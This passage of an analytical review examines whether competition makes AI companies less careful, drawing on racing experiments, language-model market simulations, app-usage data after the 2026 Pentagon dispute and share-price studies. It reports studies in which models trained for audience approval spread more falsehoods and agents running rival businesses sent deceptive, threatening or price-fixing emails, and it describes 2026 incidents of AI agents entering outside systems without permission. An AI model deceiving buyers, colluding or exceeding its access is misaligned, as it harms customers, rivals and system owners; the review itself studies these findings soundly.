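The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two fullest statistical models. In the other, the reduction was about a fifth and could easily have been due to chance. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitually reckless players tend to lead, which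 makes it hard to separate the effect of leading from the effect of being reckless.

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a losing player had good reason to choose Unsafe even without fear, because it paid more in every round and carried no risk for anyone who went on to lose.

The experiment's main limit is that it never varied the degree of competition. Every player had one rival and raced for the same prize. The study can show how people respond to each other within a race, but not whether they would have been more careful with no rival or less careful with four, which is the comparison the racing claim is about.

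Participants also risked only their own money, whereas AI failures often harm outsiders. Someone gambling with their own £2 might be either more or less careful with a stranger's money.

### Whether people who are behind take more risks

Economists have run experiments on contests since at least the 1980s. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner gets a larger share of the reward. This makes sense if losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A salesperson who is far behind in a competition for a single bonus may as well spend the last day trying to get one large but unlikely order. But the effect varies with the rules of the contest, the person's position, their gender and whether they have won before.

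These experiments predict that challengers will take more risks than leaders only if the challengers are behind in the contest that matters to them and have little to lose. Google, the incumbent in search, discussed lowering its fairness standard after OpenAI got ahead of it with ChatGPT. Google was the larger company but was behind, so this episode fits the contest experiments well only if we define the challenger by position rather than size.

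A small AI company may also have valuable prospects to protect, and unlike a player in a winner-take-all contest, it can keep its customers even if it comes second. The experiments therefore give some evidence that companies take more risks when they fall behind, but much less that small companies are more reckless in general.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race as the volunteers. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did, so a model whose average is close to the human average may still be a poor stand-in for people.

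The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to testing whether more rivals reduce safety. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the patterns differed between models.

The effect of position was also unstable. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

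A model may also choose a move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but these races are still at best weak evidence about companies, whose managers presumably know whether they are ahead.

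### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether success with an audience can make a language model less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each task, the model wrote two versions of a message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. A third model checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

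The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that the checking model flagged.

| Setting and problem | Model | Gain in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
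| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentations in Llama's sales pitches rose from about 23 to 26 per thousand, which the paper's abstract reports as a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing.

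The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the gain comes from the other training method. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The most striking figure, a 189 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is correctly paired with the 7.5-point gain, but it applies only to Qwen. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent in the same setting.

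When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles giving age, sex, education, income and type of area, disinformation in elections no longer rose on average. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18 percent across the two models and both training methods.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests the model had become more persuasive, but it does not show that lying would be profitable in a real market. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description mentioned no material. A simulated customer never receives the watch, returns it, posts an angry review or buys from another seller next time. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. The simulation therefore omits most of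 what matters to the claim that smaller companies gain when larger ones fail.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than El and Zou suggest. During training, each model's two messages competed with each other, not with a rival company's. A monopolist could train a sales model the same way to persuade more people to buy. The experiment shows that training for an audience's approval can make a model less truthful, which is a danger for any company that does it. Rivals may give a company a stronger reason to train its models this way, but El and Zou did not test that.

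### AI agents that run competing businesses

Later studies let models compete without first training them to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulation in which AI agents ran rival vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents' instructions were to operate profitably and did not mention honesty or deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6 percent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. One agent, for instance, proposed that all competitors charge $2.50 for standard items.

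An agent's odds of sending such an email were 1.65 times as high after it received one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. The first result resembles the volunteers' response to Unsafe moves, which makes it more plausible that bad conduct spreads between competitors. Better-performing models were no more likely to behave badly. Li and colleagues compared only the profits of agents with rivals and agents working alone, not their conduct, so the misconduct might have had little to do with competition.

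In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for approval points. When models had to earn enough points to stay in the game, they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. The pressure came from the threat of elimination rather than from a rival, so the experiment is more like a start-up running out of money than companies competing with each other.

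When the agents did compete in tournaments, the less harmful ones finished higher overall. But the designers chose how many points a harmful meme earned and how often moderators removed it, and the harmful agents might have won with different settings. Careful companies may therefore not have the same advantage.

Some simulations do separate competition from other kinds of pressure. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers traded in markets with reputation scores, and some markets added warranties. With warranties, deception stayed close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis, but in a price war it rose to about the level found in markets without warranties. This is better evidence for the racing claim than the vending-machine emails, because financial trouble alone did not have the same effect. But the researchers created each kind of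 pressure by describing it in the models' prompts, and deceiving a buyer differs from skipping a safety test.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that revised their own strategies while bidding against each other. They became more deceptive without being told to, and honest strategies did worse. The researchers caution that the simulation may not capture how reputations develop over a long time. If it doesn't, it overstates how profitable lying would be for a company that expects to stay in the market.

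### Role-played races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act for governments and AI companies over a simulated decade. Players have far more freedom than a choice between two buttons would give them. They can bargain, form alliances or try something the organisers had not thought of. This makes the exercise useful for finding possible ways into or out of a race, including arrangements between companies and governments that most formal models leave out.

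In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. They concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These conclusions are weaker evidence than the experiments. They come from a structured elicitation of the views of three senior facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The exercise also gives teams conflicting objectives, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, so it is unsurprising that they often race. A fairer test would run the same scenario with two teams and with five, or with compatible objectives, and record how much each team spent on safety.

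## What users did after failures: usage data and surveys

Users moved most visibly from one AI company to another at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a post by the app-data company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store that day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

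The 295 percent increase compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's, not with the number of people who had the app. Hypothetically, if one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 1,000 deleted it that Saturday. Over the first four days the uninstall rate averaged three times its usual level, so the boycott added roughly as many uninstalls as ChatGPT would normally see in eight days. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website.

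ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and by another 5 percent on the Sunday. The weekend probably explains part of the fall, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school. The fall was only 2 percent compared with the previous week. Lee also reports a 17 percent drop in visits to the website, but the dates given compare a Sunday with a Monday. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3 percent on the following Monday.

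ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 percent while ChatGPT's would hardly have changed. This helps explain how OpenAI's active users could stay roughly flat while Anthropic's rose steeply, as McCarthy reported. He told the Robert H. Smith School of Business that millions of users had moved towards Claude, but the dispute had also drawn new attention to AI assistants in general.

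Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It rose from 42nd place in Apple's App Store into the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT, and it stayed there, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Sensor Tower's figures conflict with this account, placing Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. Estimates of the jump in downloads also vary. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's American downloads rose 51 percent that Saturday, while a competitor, Appfigures, estimated 88 percent. A third company, Similarweb, estimated that the week's downloads were about 20 times January's but warned that politics might not be the only cause, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

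The boycott was over OpenAI's conduct rather than a malfunction. Protesters accused the company of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's position shortly before signing a deal of his own. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. Altman replied that his agreement contained the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had demanded. The boycott still shows that switching was easy enough for annoyed customers to leave, and Anthropic had released a feature for importing memories from other assistants.

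### Whether the gain lasted

Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users in 25 countries before the dispute and three months after it. The later estimates matter because a gain that faded within a month would not support the claim that smaller AI companies benefit when larger ones fail.

| Assistant | December 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
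|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 1,050 million | 1,110 million | +60 million |
| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | +129 million |
| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | +185 million |

Claude's growth therefore lasted, but ChatGPT grew as well. ChatGPT's share of the market fell from 52.8 percent in December to below half for the first time in March 2026, and reached 46.4 percent in May. The boycott does not seem to be the main cause, because the share had already fallen from 65.3 to 52.8 percent over the year before. ChatGPT lost about 1.0 percentage point a month during that year and about 1.3 a month from December to May, the period that included the dispute.

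India accounted for nearly a third of Claude's new users, rising from 13.3 million to 72.3 million. An American military contract seems an unlikely reason for most of them to choose Claude. Sensor Tower analyst Seema Shah attributed Claude's growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and software developers than to any single event, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*.

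Totals like these cannot show whether people who joined Claude because of the boycott stayed, since new users can replace those who leave. That would require following the people who installed Claude that weekend. Apptopia (2026), another app-data company, noted in March that Claude was getting better at keeping its users. This is encouraging for Anthropic, but it covers all Claude users and only the first weeks.

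Assistants also lose many users when nothing has gone wrong. According to data from the research company Yipit that the venture capital firm a16z published in 2025, half of ChatGPT's desktop users were still active after twelve months, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. Some of the people who deleted ChatGPT in February would have stopped using it that year anyway.

### Growing markets and shrinking shares

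The study behind McCarthy's comments, "Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future", used worldwide mobile-app data from May 2023 to December 2025. He and three colleagues examined what happened when a company released a major new model. They found little evidence that the company took business from its rivals, although they had expected it to. Every major launch they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market.

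They describe three strategies that were all working at once. OpenAI had the most users, Google could promote Gemini through its other products, and Anthropic had few users but earned more than 40 times as much per user as Google did from Gemini. They doubt this can last, because it depends on a fast-growing market, plentiful investment and customers who have not settled on a favourite.

A launch differs from a failure, though, because people might leave ChatGPT if it got worse even if a better Gemini would not draw them away. Losses are also hard to see in a market growing this fast. If a company would have added 100 million users but adds only 60 million after a scandal, it has lost 40 million potential users, but its total still rises. To detect that loss, researchers would need a reliable forecast of how many users the company would have added without the scandal.

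Market shares can also mislead in the other direction. Judging by the Sensor Tower figures, each assistant's share is its monthly users divided by the sum of all the assistants' users, so someone who uses three assistants counts three times. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, and then 50 of them start using Claude too but use ChatGPT as much as before. ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent, although it has lost no users or usage. Monthly counts can also hide a real loss, because someone who asks Claude nine of every ten questions still counts as a ChatGPT user if they open ChatGPT once a month.

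A survey can avoid both problems by asking people which assistant they mainly use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Zou works at Profound, which helps businesses appear in AI assistants' answers, so the study is not disinterested academic research. However, Profound has no obvious reason to favour one assistant. The respondents came from an online panel, and Zou weighted their answers by age and education to match the population of AI users.

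App data leave out companies that connect their own software directly to a model, so business customers have to be measured separately. Menlo Ventures surveys that market, but it is also an investor in Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). The table lists Menlo's results alongside the others, including Apptopia's app shares, which Nolan also reports.

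| What the share measures | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini or Google | Claude or Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mobile apps worldwide, data to December 2025 | 79% | 12% | under 1% |
| App market share, January 2026 | 45% | 25% | not given |
| Monthly users in 25 countries, May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Main assistant of American users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Business use, 2025 | 25% | 20% | 32% |

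OpenAI is the incumbent in every consumer measure and a challenger to Anthropic among businesses. Only changes within a single company's series are worth interpreting. Treating the first row as "before" and the third as "after" would make it look as if ChatGPT had lost nearly half its market in five months.

### A flattering ChatGPT and an offensive Grok

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. This should be a good test of whether smaller companies gain when larger ones fail, because OpenAI's main product clearly malfunctioned and more testing might have caught the problem.

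The published usage figures are too coarse to show the effect of a fault that lasted a few days. By Apptopia's measure, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, but the fault probably caused little of that decline. Google had a new model and a popular image generator, and Pichai credited the model's launch with helping Gemini grow. In December Altman declared a "code red" of his own and told employees to concentrate on the company's core products.

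*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) offers a little evidence on what users remembered. The survey ran in late 2025, about half a year after the flattery episode, and was published in March 2026. Of 170 people who described the most frustrating limitation of AI assistants, 38 mentioned invented facts, 26 mentioned refusals and censorship, and only 5 mentioned flattery, all in complaints about Claude.

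Flattery may not make people leave a product. They may even enjoy it, much as the simulated audiences in El and Zou's experiment rewarded messages that contained more falsehoods. If so, *F*, the number of customers a company loses after a failure, could be close to zero for a fault that still does harm. Customer pressure also might not make companies more careful. Respondents complained about too much restriction five times as often as about flattery, and a company that listened to them might loosen its safeguards.

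Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had two much uglier scandals. It made antisemitic remarks in July 2025, and in January 2026 it drew condemnation for producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok's share of the app market still rose from 1.6 percent in January 2025 to 15.2 percent in January 2026, its highest yet, according to Apptopia. The January 2026 figure is too early to show the full effect of the second scandal, but in March Apptopia still cited Grok's rising engagement as one reason ChatGPT's dominance was weakening.

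Sensor Tower put Grok at only 3.3 percent in May. The two companies measure different things, so this figure doesn't show a collapse after the January scandal. In Zou's June survey, 20 percent of American users had used Grok in the past month, but under 2 percent relied on it as their main assistant.

Although Grok might have grown faster without the scandals, its growth is evidence against the idea that bad behaviour reliably drives users away. Grok may have kept growing because the people who choose it want fewer restrictions. When Awan and colleagues asked people why they had adopted each assistant, the 26 Grok users in the survey rated its content policy above every other reason, including answer quality and price. The lack of restrictions that attracted them may also have made scandals more likely.

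Employers may be less forgiving. In Zou's survey, 3 percent of Grok's users had a plan paid for by their work or school, compared with 11 percent of Claude's and 20 percent of Microsoft Copilot's. This is weak evidence because Microsoft sells mainly to organisations, and companies might have ignored Grok even without a scandal.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through many steps with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside computer systems without permission. The best-known case, in July, involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached an Australian health database. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic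 cited the year's cybersecurity incidents when it warned investors that autonomous systems can have unintended results.

In the third quarter, OpenAI's growth sped up and Anthropic's slowed, the opposite of what we would expect if customers had left OpenAI for Anthropic after July. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to about $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI declined to comment, so the figure is unconfirmed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent, after growing by more than 140 percent in the previous quarter.

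OpenAI's consumers did not leave in large numbers either. The company told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, slightly up from the previous quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Anthropic's customers could have left quickly. Many of its large clients had no long-term contract, and most of its revenue came from usage charges, so a company could cut its spending without cancelling anything. Its revenue still grew by more than $5 billion in a quarter when incidents involving its own agents were in the news. Some customers may have left because of the incidents, but growth elsewhere more than made up for any lost revenue.

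Several things could explain the difference between the two companies. OpenAI had competitive new models and had cut its prices. Zvi thought people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, and he also mentioned concerns about how long Anthropic kept customers' data when they used another of its models, Fable. Any company that left over data retention was objecting to a policy rather than a malfunction.

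OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled. Its annualised revenue, what it would earn in a year at its current pace, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not changed for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In October the company had told investors that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Neither figure is confirmed. The stall followed the incidents, but also OpenAI's price cuts, its pauses in training and Anthropic's release of a strong new model.

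These failures could not have produced a clear winner, because agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into other companies' systems. Customers could have stopped using agents altogether, which would have been contagion, but the third-quarter figures show no sign that many did. Business Today describes the systems involved as experimental, so most customers had probably never used them.

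### How Anthropic grew

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a challenger that gained from a larger company's troubles. The table compares its revenue with what is known of OpenAI's. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and from an amended version, reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

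| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Unconfirmed |

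Because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently, growth rates are safer to compare than totals, provided neither company changes its method.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, before the Pentagon dispute. By then the company was also ahead of OpenAI among businesses. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put its share of business use at 32 percent and its share of coding at 42 percent. OpenAI had held half of the business market in 2023, and the article attributes the reversal to the coding ability of two Claude models. These shares match those in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, which covered only 150 technical leaders, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, even apart from Menlo's stake in Anthropic.

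Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, a period that includes the boycott. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes the growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. The revenue split supports this. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the research company Sacra. Around 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, roughly $9 billion.

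Even if every one of those smaller customers had joined because of the boycott, which is implausible, the boycott would not explain three quarters of the revenue. Much of the growth also came from customers who had chosen Anthropic before the Pentagon dispute began. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who were buying from Anthropic a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even after subtracting those who had cut back or left.

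The dispute may also have helped Anthropic win business customers. Axios thought it was spreading Claude's popularity from companies to the wider public, and a manager who first heard of Claude that way might later have bought it for an office. But President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, and OpenAI took over Pentagon work worth up to $200 million. That is little compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the company's label as a national security risk might also have worried businesses that sell to the government.

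Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's success differently, arguing in late 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so work on safety also wins customers (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If he is right, Anthropic benefits from its own reliability whether or not a rival fails. That would support the theoretical models in which competition makes products safer because customers can recognise a safe one. But Amodei was promoting his company, and sales figures would look much the same if businesses were choosing the best coding tool.

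### What users say

Zou's survey gives some support to Amodei's view. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher, as did 66 percent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of all users, but for 33 percent of coding users, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent.

Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the figures among non-users were 54 and 60 percent. If the Pentagon dispute had persuaded the general public that Claude was the trustworthy choice, its figure among non-users would probably have been higher four months later. But the people the dispute persuaded may have started using Claude, leaving the sceptics among the non-users. Zou surveyed people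 only once, so he cannot tell whether using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it choose to use it.

In the smaller survey, Awan and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Most people who switched would have come from ChatGPT anyway, because 72 percent of its users had started with it. The survey recorded which assistant people had left, but not which incident or fault had made them leave.

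The survey did include a question for paying customers about what they would do if prices rose by 25 percent. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 14 said they would switch to a competitor and 10 said they would stop using AI tools. So about four in ten of those who said they would leave ChatGPT would not go to a rival. That is close to the earlier example, in which half of the departing customers gave up on AI. The sample is tiny, the question was hypothetical, and people may react differently to a price rise than to a dangerous malfunction.

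Awan and colleagues found that 82 percent of their respondents used at least two assistants, and concluded from this that switching costs are negligible. Their respondents came mostly from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, and nearly 80 percent used AI every day. Other measures of how many people use more than one assistant give very different results.

| Group and measure | Share |
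|---|---:|
| Technology enthusiasts who used two or more assistants in six months, late 2025 | 82% |
| American users who had tried a second assistant, June 2026 | about 80% |
| American users who took different kinds of task to different assistants, June 2026 | 43% |
| App users with more than one AI app, January 2026 | about 20% |
| Consumers who paid for more than one AI subscription, 2025 | 9% |

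Trying a second assistant is easy, but relying on one is less common and paying for one is rare. Zou argues that switching gets harder the longer someone stays with an assistant, which fits the table better than the idea that switching is effortless. Even so, people who already divide their work between assistants could respond to a failure by moving only some of it. For example, they could take their legal questions from ChatGPT to Claude and keep using ChatGPT for recipes, which wouldn't change either company's count of monthly users.

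There is some evidence that being a user's first assistant helps. People who began with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.8. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to the first assistant they use. But many who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already left, leaving mostly satisfied users to rate it. If the attachment is real, it would keep customers from leaving, as high switching costs do.

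Customers also can't punish a company for a problem they don't know about. Over 80 percent of Zou's respondents worried about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on those conversations. Asked to choose between hypothetical plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and keeping the conversations out of training at only $2.97. These answers suggest that if a challenger does gain from a rival's privacy scandal, it would gain most when the scandal involved employees reading people's messages.

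## Share prices, and failures in older industries

User counts change slowly and for many reasons, so it was hard to tell how much ChatGPT's and Grok's failures had hurt their makers. Share prices react to news within hours, and economists use event studies to separate the reaction to one piece of news from other market movements.

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain how to calculate an *abnormal return*, the gap between the actual and the expected return on a company's shares. An analyst first uses an earlier period to work out how far the shares usually move when the market moves. The analyst then applies that relationship to the market's movement on the day of the news to get the expected return, and subtracts it from the actual return.

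Suppose an AI failure becomes public on a day when the whole market falls by 1 percent. The table gives invented figures for the company that failed and two possible outcomes for a rival.

| | Usual move per 1% market move | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company that failed | 1.2% | −1.2% | −4.0% | −2.8% |
| Rival, if investors expect it to gain | 0.9% | −0.9% | +0.1% | +1.0% |
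| Rival, if investors expect contagion | 0.9% | −0.9% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

In the second row, the rival's share price hardly moves, but without the news it would have fallen with the market, so investors think the failure has helped the rival. The failed company's loss can be much larger in dollars than the rival's gain. If the company that failed was worth $50 billion, it has lost $1.4 billion, while a rival worth $5 billion has gained only $50 million.

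The method works badly if the news also moves the benchmark. When Intel announced a long delay to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's gain would have raised an index of chip companies that included it, so Intel's expected return would have been too high and its loss would have looked too large. Contagion makes the loss look too small. If a company's shares fall 5 percent after a failure that also lowers an AI index by 2 percent, an analyst who expects the company to move in line with the index would attribute only 3 of the 5 points to the failure. Johannesson and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, suggest leaving the affected competitors out of the index or using only the wider market.

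### AI failures and the stock market

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found that AI incidents cost five American financial companies an average of 21.04 percent of their share value over a short period. An average of only five companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. For example, four losses of 5 percent and one of 85 percent would average 21 percent. The companies with incidents had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without, but it is hard to know how much of this weakness came from the incidents and how much existed before them.

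The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days. This loss is consistent with contagion, but an industry's shares often move more than that on a day without particular news.

Researchers have many more cases of cyber incidents, such as hacks and leaks of customer data. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, examined 167 incidents at 73 companies between 2012 and 2022. On average the companies lost 0.89 percent over the three days around the news. An ordinary test puts that at the edge of statistical significance, with a t-statistic of −1.95. (The usual cutoff is about −1.96.)

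But share prices swing more than usual around big news, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together, so 167 incidents contain less independent information than they seem to. Once Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both problems, the t-statistic shrank to −0.16. The average loss was still 0.89 percent, but it could easily have been due to chance. Earlier studies reported losses of similar size as significant without making both corrections.

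Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3 percent, although this result was only moderately significant. The average breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion and the median one $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. The preprint also highlights an average loss of 5.2 percent for health companies. I would not rely on that figure, because it is not statistically significant and a second estimation method in the same paper gives a gain of 1.4 percent.

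Breaches may stand out because customers act on them. Maréchal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that after a breach, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. A leak of users' conversations with an AI system might therefore cost its maker more than an equally embarrassing false answer.

Most of the companies in these studies don't develop AI. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks thousands of accounts, its customers may move to another bank, but the detector's supplier could keep all its other clients. Such cases can show whether investors fear AI failures, but not whether one AI developer gains from another's failure.

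### Too little price history for the main developers

An event study needs a long record of ordinary trading days to estimate how a share usually behaves. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper on an unrelated subject, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so nobody could apply that standard to Anthropic until about November 2027. Its first weeks of trading were also unusual, as the shares fell below the listing price and then climbed to 45 percent above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI was still unlisted, so it had no publicly traded shares to study.

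Google's parent, Alphabet, has decades of price history, but its advertising business can hide its chatbot's effect on the share price. The fall after Bard's error was unusually visible, but it coincided with Microsoft's launch of a rival product, so the error may not have been the only cause.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared how share prices moved after two Chinese companies released strong models. These releases were competitors' successes rather than failures, but they show which companies' shares respond to a rival's news.

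| Company | After DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | After Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which specialise in AI models, fell far more after Kimi K3 than shares in Alibaba, which also develops models but has other large businesses. Taboga did not subtract expected returns, and warns that company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices. Still, a study of AI failures limited to the largest technology companies could miss an effect that would be obvious at a specialist.

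Another problem is that share prices can react late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had tried the model and analysts had written about it. A three-day window around the release would have missed most of the reaction. The companies' investments in each other also make the result harder to interpret. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic took customers from Google's Gemini, Alphabet's shareholders would recover some of the loss.

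### When competitors gained and when they suffered

Recalls of cars and drugs were among the first product failures that economists studied through share prices. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, estimated that a recall reduced a company's value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost. They interpreted the rest largely as lost reputation. Competitors' shares fell too, which suggests contagion.

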